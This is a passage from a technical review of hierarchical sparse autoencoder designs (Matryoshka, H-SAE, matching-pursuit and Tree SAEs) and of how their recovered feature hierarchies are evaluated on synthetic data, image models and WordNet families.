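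A tilted parent also distorts its children. If the animal latent writes a little of both "dog" and "cat", it adds some "cat" on every dog token, which the dog latent has to subtract. So each child latent has a small negative component along its siblings.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on synthetic data with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each. Standard and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents into the children. The Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but made siblings interfere negatively with one another.

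Chanin and colleagues propose giving each level's loss its own weight. They report that tuning these weights can make the latents cleaner, although some absorption and hedging remain. In the two-feature example, cutting the inner loss's weight to a quarter lowers the best angle from about 9 to 4 degrees. With an L1 penalty, this change also raises the best amount of partial absorption from about λ to about 2.5λ.

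Results from Bussmann and colleagues fit this trade-off. They weighted each level by the number of latents it added, which reduced the influence of the small inner SAEs. Gemma then predicted text from the reconstructions about as well as with a BatchTopK SAE, but absorption increased. When they used ten levels instead of five, absorption fell slightly, but text prediction and the interpretability of the latents became much worse. One would expect this if the extra levels caused more hedging, though they did not measure hedging directly.

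No single set of weights can be right for every pair of features. In the calculation, the best angle depends on how often the child is active alongside the parent, and this frequency is different for "corgi" and "dog" than for "dog" and "animal". An SAE may contain thousands of such pairs, but it has only a few levels to weight.

### Sub-dictionaries behind a gate

Another way to prevent absorption is to build the implication from child to parent into the encoder. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, attach a small SAE to every latent of an ordinary TopK SAE. They call the result a hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE. It encodes a vector in three steps:

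1. The top-level SAE selects its 32 most active latents.
2. For each of these, the H-SAE projects the vector into a subspace of four or eight dimensions that belongs to that latent. A small SAE with 16 or 64 sub-latents then selects one sub-latent.
3. The decoder adds up the directions of the selected latents and sub-latents.

A latent's small SAE runs only when the latent fires, so a corgi sub-latent can't fire in place of its dog latent.

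The design follows Park and colleagues' geometry in that the top-level latent supplies the vector for "dog" and the sub-latent supplies the step from "dog" to "corgi". However, it uses fewer dimensions than that geometry requires. Sixteen alternatives need 15 dimensions if the model can vary their probabilities freely, but an H-SAE with 16 sub-latents per latent gives them only four.

The gate alone doesn't make the top-level latent meaningful. If every dog token activated some breed's sub-latent, the dog latent could write almost any direction, because the sub-latents could add whatever was missing. Muchane and colleagues therefore add the top level's own reconstruction error to the loss, with a weight of 0.1. In the two-feature calculation, that weight tilts the parent's direction by less than 2 degrees. A Matryoshka SAE with such a low inner weight would be vulnerable to absorption, but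 here the gate already prevents absorption between a latent and its own sub-latents.

The gate does not prevent absorption between latents within the top level. If "animal" and "dog" both have top-level latents, the dog latent can absorb the animal latent, just as in any TopK SAE.

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs and TopK SAEs on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. The H-SAEs reconstructed the vectors better at every width tested. Part of this advantage comes from using more latents. An H-SAE with 32 active top-level latents can also use up to 32 sub-latents, while the TopK SAE has only its 32 latents. The sub-latents add little computation, because the H-SAE runs only the small SAEs that belong to active latents. An H-SAE with 64 sub-latents per latent was about as accurate as a standard SAE that needed four times the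 computation.

The H-SAEs also had less absorption on the first-letter test, and absorption grew more slowly with width. To look for duplicate latents, Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight most active latents at the end of each version. On a scale from 0 (the same eight) to 16 (none in common), English and French differed by 8.4 in the H-SAE and 9.8 in the standard SAE. The improvement was similar for the other five language pairs. Even in the H-SAE, more than half of the top latents differed between English and each of the other languages.

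The gate allows several kinds of relation between a latent and its sub-latents. A latent for question words had sub-latents for "what", "where" and "who", which are kinds of question word. A latent for marriage had sub-latents for engagement and divorce, which are related to marriage but not kinds of it. A latent for the Bay Area had a sub-latent for Stanford, which is a place within the area. The gate enforces the same implication in all three cases, so it doesn't distinguish between these relations.

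Allowing only one sub-latent at a time also assumes that a concept divides into alternatives in only one way. Base64 text, for example, divides both by type of character and by encoded content. *Digging Deeper* (2026) uses a related design that lets several sub-latents fire under each active latent.

### Matching pursuit

Costa and colleagues changed how the encoder selects latents. A standard encoder computes all activations at once, so a latent's value doesn't depend on what the others have already explained. Their matching-pursuit SAE starts with the whole vector as its remainder, r, and repeats these steps:

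1. Find the latent whose decoder direction d has the largest dot product with r.
2. Activate it at that value, d · r.
3. Subtract its contribution, (d · r)d, from r.

After each subtraction, the remainder is orthogonal to the direction just used. Suppose the dictionary contains orthogonal unit vectors p and c, and the input is 2p + c. The encoder first selects p with coefficient 2, leaving c, and then selects c with coefficient 1. If broad and narrow features have orthogonal directions, as Park and colleagues' geometry implies for "animal" and the step from "animal" to "dog", this procedure can separate them one at a time.

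The encoder does not force the dictionary to contain those two directions. In the original example, the vectors are p and p + c. A dictionary with p and (p + c)/√2 can rebuild either vector in one step, whereas a dictionary with p and c needs two steps for p + c. With a limit of one step, the first dictionary, which shows absorption, has the lower error. With two steps their errors are equal, but the absorbing dictionary needs only one step, and a real SAE could use the other for a different feature. The incentive to absorb therefore remains with this encoder.

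In Costa and colleagues' synthetic data, the matching-pursuit SAE was the only type they tested that recovered both the separation between parents and children and the similarities among siblings. When they made features at the same level more similar, it eventually lost the similarities within a level but kept the levels apart. Directions at different levels were orthogonal in this data, as the design assumes, so the test shows that the SAE works when that assumption holds.

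On four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, it reconstructed activation vectors better than the other SAEs at the same sparsity. Researchers can also change the number of steps after training, because an additional step never increases the error. A TopK SAE may become less accurate if the number of active latents differs from the number used in training.

Matching-pursuit SAEs did not show these advantages on the first-letter test. On GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues found that they had the best reconstruction but did much worse than TopK SAEs on absorption and splitting. The matching-pursuit SAEs' decoder directions were also more similar to one another. Costa and colleagues had found the same in vision models, where the latents selected for one input were well separated but the dictionary as a whole contained many similar directions. A family of latents that each include the full parent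 vector would produce this pattern, since the encoder needs only one of them at a time.

Matching pursuit also gives no explicit links between latents. It selects latents in order for each input, but the order goes by size, so a strong narrow feature can come before a weak broad one. Costa and colleagues present the design as a tool for studying a particular kind of structure, not as a better SAE in general. They warn that it may work poorly for flat sets of categories and that its step-by-step choices may be fragile under heavy noise.

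### Tree SAEs

Cao and colleagues combine a gate with nested losses. Their Tree SAE arranges its latents in two or four levels and gives each latent either a parent at an earlier level or no parent. If zᵢ is the ordinary activation of a latent, its final activation is

zᵢ if its parent fires, and 0 otherwise

A latent without a parent can always fire. The rule applies at each level, so the last latent in a chain of three can fire only when the other two do. Unlike sub-latents in an H-SAE, all latents work in the full activation space, and the chain can extend beyond two levels.

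The loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each level, as in a Matryoshka SAE. Cao and colleagues argue that this pushes a parent's decoder direction toward the concept its child represents, which is their reconstruction condition. Their proof considers one parent and one child on an input that contains a single concept, with direction d*. If the two decoder directions are orthogonal and the activations are the best possible, the losses are

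ordinary loss: 1 − (d* · dₚ)² − (d* · d꜀)²

cumulative loss: 2 − 2(d* · dₚ)² − (d* · d꜀)²

The parent's alignment counts twice in the cumulative loss, because the parent contributes to both reconstructions. Three cases show the effect:

| | d* · dₚ | d* · d꜀ | Ordinary loss | Cumulative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent unrelated to the concept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both partly aligned | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
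| Parent represents the concept alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary loss is the same in all three cases, so it allows an unrelated parent. The cumulative loss penalises an unrelated parent, but it is lowest when the parent takes over the child's concept and the child has nothing left to represent. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen. A parent with several children can't match all of them at once, so its direction has to be a compromise that fits them all fairly well. This would be another case of hedging, because the direction would include some of what is specific to each child as well as what they share.

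Cao and colleagues also have to decide which children to give to which parents. A child under a parent that seldom fires gets little training and may die, meaning it stops firing altogether. They therefore reassign dead children periodically during training. They define a parent's capacity as the total training loss on all inputs where it fires, and distribute children so that the smallest capacity per child is as large as possible. For example, with four children and two parents with capacities of 90 and 30, the first parent gets three children and the second gets one, so both parents have a capacity per child of 30.

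This rule sends children to the parents with the most unexplained error, whether or not those parents' concepts have many subkinds. A latent that fires on a large share of tokens accumulates a large capacity and tends to get many children. The rule therefore favours latents like 3098, the dense false parent. Children also move only if they die, so a child can stay under an unrelated parent that fires often enough to keep the child in use.

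Cao and colleagues trained their main SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents and L0 from 32 to 80. Both versions of the Tree SAE had much less absorption and splitting than the TopK SAE, and about as little as Matryoshka SAEs. Both also reconstructed the vectors better than the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs did. Their latents were slightly more similar to one another than Matryoshka latents were, which suggests a little more composition. With 6,144 latents, Tree SAEs did better than Matryoshka SAEs on most of these tests, but with 49,152 the two were about equal.

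The Tree SAEs also contained substantially more pairs that passed Cao and colleagues' combined test of coverage and reconstruction. Pairs the tree assigned passed slightly more often than pairs identified from firings in the same SAE. These results are weaker evidence than a test with human-labelled hierarchies would be, because the gate guarantees coverage and the loss encourages the alignment that the test measures. Some assigned pairs still failed. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time on average, so they were mostly not duplicates.

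The main drawback is dead latents. Cao and colleagues say that Tree SAEs have many more of them than other SAEs, and they attribute this to the rigid gate. In one of their experiments, on a four-level Tree SAE with an L0 of 32, reassignment reduced the share of dead latents almost to zero, compared with 8% at one level without it. This seems to contradict their account, but in that experiment they also applied the loss term that revives dead latents at every level. For the main results they applied it only at the first level, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead, so users of the design have to choose between better reconstruction and fewer dead latents. Cao and colleagues suggest that a softer gate might help.

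### Learned and imposed links

In a Matryoshka SAE, the researcher fixes the sizes of the groups, and training determines everything else. If a dog latent in the second group fires only when an animal latent in the first group does, the SAE learned that relationship in training, since its design doesn't require it. However, the SAE doesn't label any latent's parents, so researchers have to find them using coverage or another method for trained SAEs, and these methods make errors.

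H-SAEs and Tree SAEs list their links, but the gate would enforce full coverage even if a researcher assigned parents at random, so full coverage is not evidence about the model. These SAEs can learn the content of the latents, and a Tree SAE can also learn which assignments keep a child in use. Evidence for a real hierarchy has to come from what they learn, such as whether the child's inputs are a meaningful subset of the parent's.

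One could remove the gate from a trained Tree SAE and count how often each child fires without its parent. If a corgi latent almost never did, the implication would hold in the activation vectors and the gate would be redundant. If it often did, the gate would be creating the link. This test would not be conclusive, because the child's encoder was never trained to keep it off when its parent is off. The encoder may respond to inputs that the gate always blocked, even if the underlying features form a true pair.

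Both gated designs also limit each latent to one parent, so linking "corgi" to both "dog" and "Welsh breed" would take two corgi latents. A Matryoshka SAE has no such limit, since the inputs that activate one latent can all activate several others too.

| Design | What sets the hierarchy | Explicit links | Reconstruction | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | nested losses over ordered groups | no | 70% of variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK (Gemma-2-2B, L0 40) | hedging; about 50% more training time |
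| H-SAE | a gate from each latent to its own small SAE | yes, two levels | better than TopK, with up to twice as many active latents (Gemma-2-2B) | one sub-latent at a time; absorption still possible within the top level |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | step-by-step selection, with no fixed levels | no | better than the other SAEs tested (four vision models, GPT-2 small) | more absorption than TopK on GPT-2 small |
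| Tree SAE | a gate, cumulative losses and reassignment of children | yes, two or four levels | better than TopK and Matryoshka (GPT-2 small) | many dead latents; some unrelated parents |

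## How good are the recovered hierarchies when they are tested?

An SAE can have little absorption and good reconstruction without its latents forming a sensible hierarchy. Researchers have tested the hierarchy itself against general requirements that any hierarchy should meet, the built-in hierarchy of synthetic data, and human taxonomies such as WordNet.

### Requirements that need no known hierarchy

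Grandien and colleagues drew up seven requirements, based on earlier work on taxonomies, semantic networks and SAEs. Each has a score that a researcher can compute from images and activations alone, without knowing the right answer.

At a minimum, each latent should stand for something people can understand. Grandien and colleagues approximate this with the monosemanticity score, which Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. The score measures the similarity among images that activate a latent. It averages the cosine similarity between the embeddings (vectors from an image model) of each pair of images, giving more weight to pairs on which the latent fires strongly. For example, if a latent fires at full strength on two photos of corgis and at half strength on a photo of a sofa, the corgi pair has a weight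 of 1 and each corgi-sofa pair has a weight of 0.5. If the corgi photos have a similarity of 0.9 and each has a similarity of 0.3 with the sofa, the score is (0.9 + 0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.6.

Grandien and colleagues test the graph against two requirements. A child should be more specific than its parent, which they measure with hierarchical abstractness, the share of links in which the child has the higher monosemanticity score. Children of the same parent should also resemble one another, which they measure by comparing the average embedding of each child's top 20 images.

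The other four requirements concern how parents and children fire on the same inputs. Suppose a tennis latent has two children, one for rackets and one for serves, with these activations on five images:

| Image | Tennis latent | Racket latent | Serve latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are then:

| Requirement | Score | In the example |
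|---|---|---|
| Activation implication | the parent's activation coverage of the child | 3/3 for rackets |
| Activation dominance | share of joint firings on which the parent is at least as strong as the child | 2/3 for rackets |
| Frequent refinement | share of the parent's firings on which at least one child fires | 4/5 |
| Conditional correlation | rank correlation between the parent's activation and its strongest child's, on inputs where a child fires | −1 |

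Grandien and colleagues don't expect perfect scores on all four. A tennis latent should sometimes fire without any of its child latents, for example on a picture of an empty court if the SAE has no latent for courts.

### Soft absorption

In the example, the tennis latent has perfect coverage of both children, but it fires more weakly as they fire more strongly. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, as opposed to hard absorption, where the parent stops firing altogether.

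This pattern could arise without any reconstruction error under the arrangement in Chanin and colleagues' proof, where the parent latent has encoder direction p − δc and the child latent has decoder direction c + δp. If the parent feature has strength s and the child feature has strength t, the parent latent fires at s − δt and the child latent supplies the missing δt.

With δ = 0.5 and a parent feature of strength 1, the parent latent fires at 0.8 when the child feature has strength 0.4, at 0.5 when it has strength 1, and at 0.2 when it has strength 1.6. Chanin and colleagues call this weakened firing partial absorption. At strength 2 the parent latent stops firing, which is hard absorption. So a single pair of latents can show both forms, depending on the child feature's strength on a given input. Conditional correlation adds a way to check whether the weakening grows with the child feature's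 strength.

The score is limited because it also depends on how the two features' strengths vary in the data. If they always rise together, so that s = t, the parent latent in this example fires at 0.5s, and the correlation is +1 even though half of the parent's contribution is missing. If the strengths are unrelated, an SAE with no absorption scores about 0. A clearly negative correlation is better evidence of soft absorption, because without absorption it would require one feature to tend to be weaker when the other is stronger.

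### Six types of SAE on images

Grandien and colleagues trained six types of SAE, each with about 6,144 latents, on vectors from CLIP, the image model DINOv2, and Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. The types included the TopK SAE, the Matryoshka SAE with nested widths, the matching-pursuit SAE and the H-SAE.

The fifth was a Matryoshka SAE that nests sparsity instead of width. It reconstructs each vector several times from the same dictionary, using the 64 most active latents, then 128, and so on up to all 6,144. Absorption reduces the number of active latents needed, which helps only when that number is tightly limited, so the looser levels probably encourage it less. The sixth, EWG-SAE, divides its latents into groups and penalises latents in larger groups more heavily for firing.

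The H-SAE defines its own links. For the others, Grandien and colleagues used their 90% coverage threshold, so high activation implication is a result of how they chose the links. The CLIP results, averaged over three training runs, were:

| SAE | Latents in the graph | Latents at the third level or deeper | Average monosemanticity | Average overlap between siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
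| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Matryoshka, nested widths | 1,012 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 | about random | 0.00 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | – | – | – |

The overlap between two siblings is the number of images on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does.

The ordinary TopK SAE did surprisingly well for a design with no mechanism for hierarchy. Its child features were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings resembled one another. But parents seldom fired together with any of their children, and when they did, their activation strengths were largely inconsistent with each other. EWG-SAE was no better and often slightly worse.

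The Matryoshka SAE with nested widths had less absorption, but its latents were mostly broad. Its monosemanticity was close to the value for randomly chosen images, and its children were more specific than their parents only about as often as expected by chance. The same design did much better on the first-letter test with Gemma-2-2B. The two tests measure different things, since a latent can fire on all the inputs it should without being more specific than its parent.

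Nested sparsity gave the best results overall. It was the only design whose graph had many latents below the second level, and its parents often fired with at least one child. However, about 1,700 of its latents had an overlap above 0.5 with their closest sibling, which suggests that up to half of the graph may be near-duplicates. Near-duplicates would inflate the refinement score, because a child that almost copies its parent fires nearly every time the parent does. The scores at different depths also suggest duplication, since specificity rose clearly from the first level to the second and then hardly changed, while parents and children fired together more and more often.

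The H-SAE's parents and children fired together, as its gate requires, but their activation strengths were poorly correlated. The children were almost never more specific than their parents, because many had no clear meaning. For instance, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no obvious connection to either.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the H-SAE. Its graph includes all of its latents, whereas the other graphs include only those that passed the coverage threshold and remained after pruning. It also had just 361 top-level latents, so each had to be broad. The sub-latents that Muchane and colleagues found on text made more sense.

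Matching pursuit left 6% of the variance in CLIP's vectors unexplained, compared with about 11% for the TopK SAE, but it was the only design with no graph. Reconstruction quality was therefore a poor indicator of the hierarchy.

The average conditional correlation was above zero in every type with a graph, but it was negative for many individual parents. Grandien and colleagues conclude that soft absorption remains unsolved, and suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent firings might be more useful than a sparser one without structure. They attribute the problems to how SAEs are trained rather than to the vectors, because the main trends were similar for all three image models.

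### What the scores can miss

To validate the two graph scores, Grandien and colleagues applied them to the ImageNet hierarchy, which arranges 1,000 image categories in a tree. They treated class membership as a latent's activation. The child was more specific than its parent in 94% of links, and the average similarity between siblings was 0.86. A good hierarchy therefore scores well, but this test doesn't show that a bad one would score poorly.

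Hierarchical abstractness is especially prone to false positives because low monosemanticity counts as a sign of breadth. An animal latent scores low on monosemanticity because animals look different from one another, but a latent that fires on unrelated images also scores low. A meaningless parent would therefore pass the test with almost any coherent child. Grandien and colleagues say the graph scores are trustworthy only if the latents are reasonable.

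Small differences in monosemanticity scores also match human judgment poorly. Pach and colleagues asked 71 people which of two sets of images was more focused on a single thing. The answers agreed with the scores 79% of the time overall and 93.5% when the two scores were far apart, but only 56% when they differed by less than 0.1. Hierarchical abstractness counts a child as more specific however small the difference is, so when two linked latents have nearly equal scores, its ordering would match people's judgment only slightly more often than chance.

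The examples show another way a high score can mislead. In one CLIP hierarchy, the children of a "pool" latent responded to swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. CLIP learned from captions, so the word "pool" probably brought these images together. In another, angels appeared among the birds, presumably because of their wings. Both groups reflect something real about CLIP, but neither is a hierarchy of kinds. The similarity between such images would also be higher when measured with CLIP's own embeddings than when judged by people.

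### Synthetic data with a known hierarchy

With synthetic data, the researcher knows which features are present and which are parents. In earlier synthetic tests with small sets of features, standard SAEs left gaps in the parents. Plascencia (2026) looked for similar failures on a larger scale in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. The experiment follows a protocol from Lionel Levine's MAIS research agenda for testing when an SAE recovers the true features and when it merges parents with children.

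The generator gives each of 256 features a random direction in 64 dimensions and groups the features into 128 pairs. A fraction γ of the pairs are nested, meaning the child can be present only when its parent is. An ordinary feature is present on 1 in 32 inputs, but a nested child is present on only 1 in 1,024 because its parent must also be present. Each feature that is present gets a random strength between 1 and 2, and the activation vector is the sum of the present features' directions, each multiplied by its strength.

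Plascencia trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on this data. An SAE counts as recovering the dictionary if every feature has its own latent whose cosine similarity with it is at least 0.95. It counts as merging two features if one of its latents is almost exactly a mixture of both and has a cosine similarity of at most 0.9 with either. The absorbing code from the two-feature example would count as a merge, because its child latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both features. A milder case, such as the latent for "short", would not, because only a small part of its direction comes from the letter S.

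Plascencia ran ten of the full protocol's 165 combinations of γ, penalty and dictionary width, with 20 random starting points each. None of the 200 SAEs recovered the dictionary, and none merged a pair, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but at most 3.6% of the features in any setting had a matching latent. The median feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.73. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

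Neither more training nor a different optimiser changed the result. In one setting, doubling the number of updates raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia also tested all 165 combinations with the faster training method that most SAE researchers use, and again found no recovery and no merging in 3,300 runs. A third of these runs used 128 latents, which is too few to recover 256 features. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 latents helped most, but raised the share of matched features only from 0.1% to 3.6%.

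This result provides little evidence about whether nesting causes absorption, because the SAEs never reached a sparse code. On average, four to eight features were present on each input, while between 75 and 123 latents were active, counting even very faint activations. In 64 dimensions, 64 independent directions are enough to write any vector exactly, so a code with 75 active latents can reconstruct any input without finding a single true feature. The pressure toward absorption was also weak, because in the earlier calculation the L0 saved by absorption equals the child's frequency, which is below 0.1% here.

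The effect of γ is also hard to interpret in this design, because raising γ makes children both dependent on their parents and 32 times rarer. Plascencia notes this and proposes a control in which the frequencies match. The firmest conclusion is that the SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly even though they had learned very few of the features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, obtained much better recovery on a larger synthetic model. The model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 10,880 of them arranged in 128 trees. Each parent has four children, at most one of which can be present at a time, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. They trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents because they expect SAEs for real language models to have fewer latents than there are features, too.

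The latents of the best design, a Matryoshka SAE, detected their closest features with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the vectors contained information that the SAEs failed to extract. Matching-pursuit SAEs again had the best reconstruction but poor latents. Their reconstruction improved and their latents got worse when the features interfered more with one another. In a variant with trees six levels deep, the Matryoshka SAE still had the best latents and matching pursuit the best reconstruction.

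Differences in interference may explain part of the contrast with Plascencia's result. With eight features present in 64 dimensions, the other features add random variation along any one feature's direction, about a third as large as the feature's own strength. In SynthSAEBench, with about 34 features present in 768 dimensions, the figure is about a fifth. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also set each SAE's L0 to between 15 and 45, so their SAEs couldn't learn the dense codes that Plascencia found.

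SynthSAEBench scores latents one at a time, so it doesn't measure whether the links between them match the trees. It does penalize absorption, because a parent latent that misses its child's inputs gets a lower F1 score. Chanin used the same synthetic model to test whether some of SAEBench's measures track the true quality of an SAE. Researchers could test the scores of Grandien and colleagues in the same way, by comparing the graph with the highest score to the real one.

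### Vision models and the ImageNet taxonomy

A human taxonomy provides a known hierarchy for a real model, although the model may not organise its concepts in the same way. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) compared SAE latents with ImageNet's hierarchy, which comes from WordNet. They trained a ReLU SAE with 12,288 latents on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, using the class token, a single vector that summarises the whole image.

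For each latent, they list the ImageNet classes that activate it and find the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. One score, ontological coverage, is the share of that category's classes that activate the latent. The other is the average number of steps in the tree from the activating classes up to the category, which measures how broad the category is. At layer 24, for example, one latent fired on seven of ImageNet's 59 bird classes, so its coverage was 7/59, or 0.119.

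In the early layers, the class token contained almost no information about the image. At layer 24, most latents fired either on a single class or on many unrelated ones. By layer 36, 90 latents fired on every class in a category with more than one class, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays. These measurements conflict with a sentence in the paper's discussion, which states that early layers match the taxonomy better.

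The 90 latents are under 1% of the dictionary, but the measure is strict. If a latent fired on all 59 bird classes and one boat class, the smallest category containing all 60 would be near the top of the tree, and coverage would fall to around 6%. Small categories, however, are easy to cover. A latent that responds to two similar-looking classes gets full coverage if WordNet groups just those two. Olson and colleagues report no comparison with a shuffled taxonomy, so it is unclear how many of the 90 would appear by chance or through visual similarity alone.

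The study also tests individual latents, not the links between them. A whale latent with full coverage shows that the SAE has a latent for a broad category, but not that it also has latents for particular whales or that the whale latent still fires when those latents do.

### HiPACE and the cost of keeping the children

*HiPACE* presents a theory of when an SAE should represent a family by its parent alone, and includes a test on WordNet families. It is by Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one that studied concept lattices.

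*HiPACE* uses "absorption" to mean that the parent's direction replaces the children, which is the reverse of its meaning in the first-letter experiment. An SAE could avoid one problem and still have the other.

In the theory, the parent has a direction v of length 1. Each child's direction is v + αrᵢ, where the rᵢ are unit vectors orthogonal to v and to each other. The number α sets how much the children differ. If k children are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, which equals kv plus k child-specific parts, each of length α.

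The SAE pays the squared reconstruction error plus λ for each active latent. With one latent per child, the error is 0 and the cost is λk. With one latent for the parent, the SAE can write kv but misses all the child-specific parts, so the cost is α²k + λ. The parent latent is at least as cheap when λ reaches the threshold

λ = α²k/(k − 1)

For k = 3 and α² = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75. The costs on either side of it are:

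| λ | Three child latents (3λ) | One parent latent (1.5 + λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.50 |

The threshold would be 1.0 with two children present and would approach 0.5 with very many. With only one child present, there is no threshold. One latent is active either way, and the child latent has no error, so its loss is always lower. This limits how far the theory applies to kinds, because a single token seldom refers to both an apple and a banana, though a picture may show both. The theory better fits families whose members often occur together, such as the parts of an object.

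The theory also predicts that a Matryoshka SAE will drop children at a lower λ. If nested training has already fixed one latent to the parent's direction, each child-specific latent adds a penalty of λ and removes an error of α², so the threshold falls to α², or 0.5 in the example. This doesn't contradict the finding that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, since that finding concerns cases where the parent latent fails to fire.

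On synthetic data, the predicted threshold was within about 5% of the observed one in all 30 settings. But this check compared the costs of the two codes on random inputs without training an SAE, so it mainly confirms the arithmetic. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs, the switch happened close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The other four SAEs kept a parent latent alongside child-specific ones.

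### Testing HiPACE on Pythia-160m

Zhang and colleagues also studied a real model, Pythia-160m, using public TopK SAEs and families of nouns from WordNet, where Park and colleagues also got their concepts. They could not observe how many children the model represents as present at once, so they used the family's size, K, instead of k. Families with a higher threshold should be harder to collapse into their parent.

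The preregistered main test measured how often the members of a family shared the same most active latent. The predicted correlation between this frequency and the threshold was −0.6 or lower, but the correlation across 50 families was +0.41.

Zhang and colleagues traced this to family size. In a family of four, the most common top latent must account for at least a quarter of the members, but in a family of ten the minimum is a tenth. Small families also have higher thresholds, because K/(K − 1) is larger for them. Together, these effects produce a positive correlation unrelated to absorption. After correcting for this, they found correlations close to zero, so the original test did not support the theory.

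They replaced it with a measure of the dictionary itself: the similarity between the SAE's decoder directions and the family's parent direction, minus the average similarity for the children's directions. They chose the details on the same 50 families, using a different way to estimate the parent direction at each of two layers, then fixed them before testing new families. With family size held constant, the measure's correlation with the threshold was −0.605 across 75 new families at layer 6 and −0.914 across 41 at layer 11.

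The new families make it unlikely that Zhang and colleagues merely fitted the measure to the first 50, but they don't show that the measure tests the theory. When family size is constant, the threshold depends only on α², which is how much the children differ. The correlation therefore means that the parent's direction stands out less in the dictionary when the children vary more. This could happen simply because an SAE places its latents where the activation vectors are, without switching at any particular penalty.

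A control replaced the real children with the same number of children from other families. None of 500 such shuffles matched either of the main correlations, so the result depends on real families. But the shuffles did not control for word frequency, length of the decoder directions, depth in WordNet or similarity between the words. If members of real families tend to be about equally common, for example, that could account for part of the difference. The results also come from one small model.

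Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. Adding a family's parent direction at layer 6 raised the score of the correct parent category relative to the alternatives by a median of 0.052, which increases the odds by about 5%. Reversing the direction lowered the score by 0.047, and random directions had almost no effect. But adding a child's direction also raised the score by 0.052, as would be expected if each child's direction contains the parent's. The experiment therefore shows that the family as a whole affects the output, but doesn't show that the model has a separate parent feature. Zhang and colleagues suggest separating the effects by repeating the experiment with parent and child directions made orthogonal.

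## Does the hierarchy belong to the model or to the method?

The WordNet experiment on Pythia-160m left open whether the model has a separate parent feature, and the same doubt applies to any hierarchy that an SAE produces. Suppose a dog latent fires almost only where an animal latent does, and people agree about what each responds to. To conclude that the model itself organises dogs under animals, a researcher has to assume that:

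1. both latents match features that the model uses;
2. the relation between the latents matches a relation between those features;
3. another reasonable method would find the same relation.

The last assumption matters because two equally good SAEs might give different results for the relation, and at least one of those results would then be an effect of how the SAE was trained.

### Latents and the features a model uses

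Interventions give the best evidence that latents match something the model uses. In the first-letter experiment, the latent for "short" affected Gemma-2-2B's answer through its small S component. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7, varying only the random initial weights, and measured how often each latent had a close match in the other runs. They then removed groups of latents from the reconstruction and fed the result back into the model.

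Removing latents that appeared in nearly every run made the model's predictions much worse. Removing latents that almost never reappeared did little damage, although four times as many were removed to compensate for their firing less often. The predictions evidently depend on what the stable latents contribute, but this doesn't show that each one matches a single feature. Removing a latent for red triangles would also do damage if the model had separate features for "red" and "triangle" but none for the combination.

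A sensible description of a latent is weaker evidence. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described a sample of latents, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a text had activated the latent. In many settings the random and trained networks scored similarly, although the random networks did worse in the smallest models. When Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. A network that gives each token a consistent vector can therefore produce latents that are easy to describe, even if it has learned nothing.

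In trained networks, though, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. A latent for animals in general has to respond to many different words, so this is some evidence that such latents come from training. But Heap and colleagues did not examine links between latents, and a narrow latent for one word could appear in either kind of network.

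Even accurate latents would reveal the model's whole hierarchy only if the model stored all of it as directions. There is good evidence that models represent many properties this way. The strong feature hypothesis is the broader claim that everything a model represents has its own direction, with a meaning people can understand. If so, a large enough catalogue of these directions would describe the model's entire computation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, follow Smith in pointing out that plans to list all of a model's features assume a single objective decomposition.

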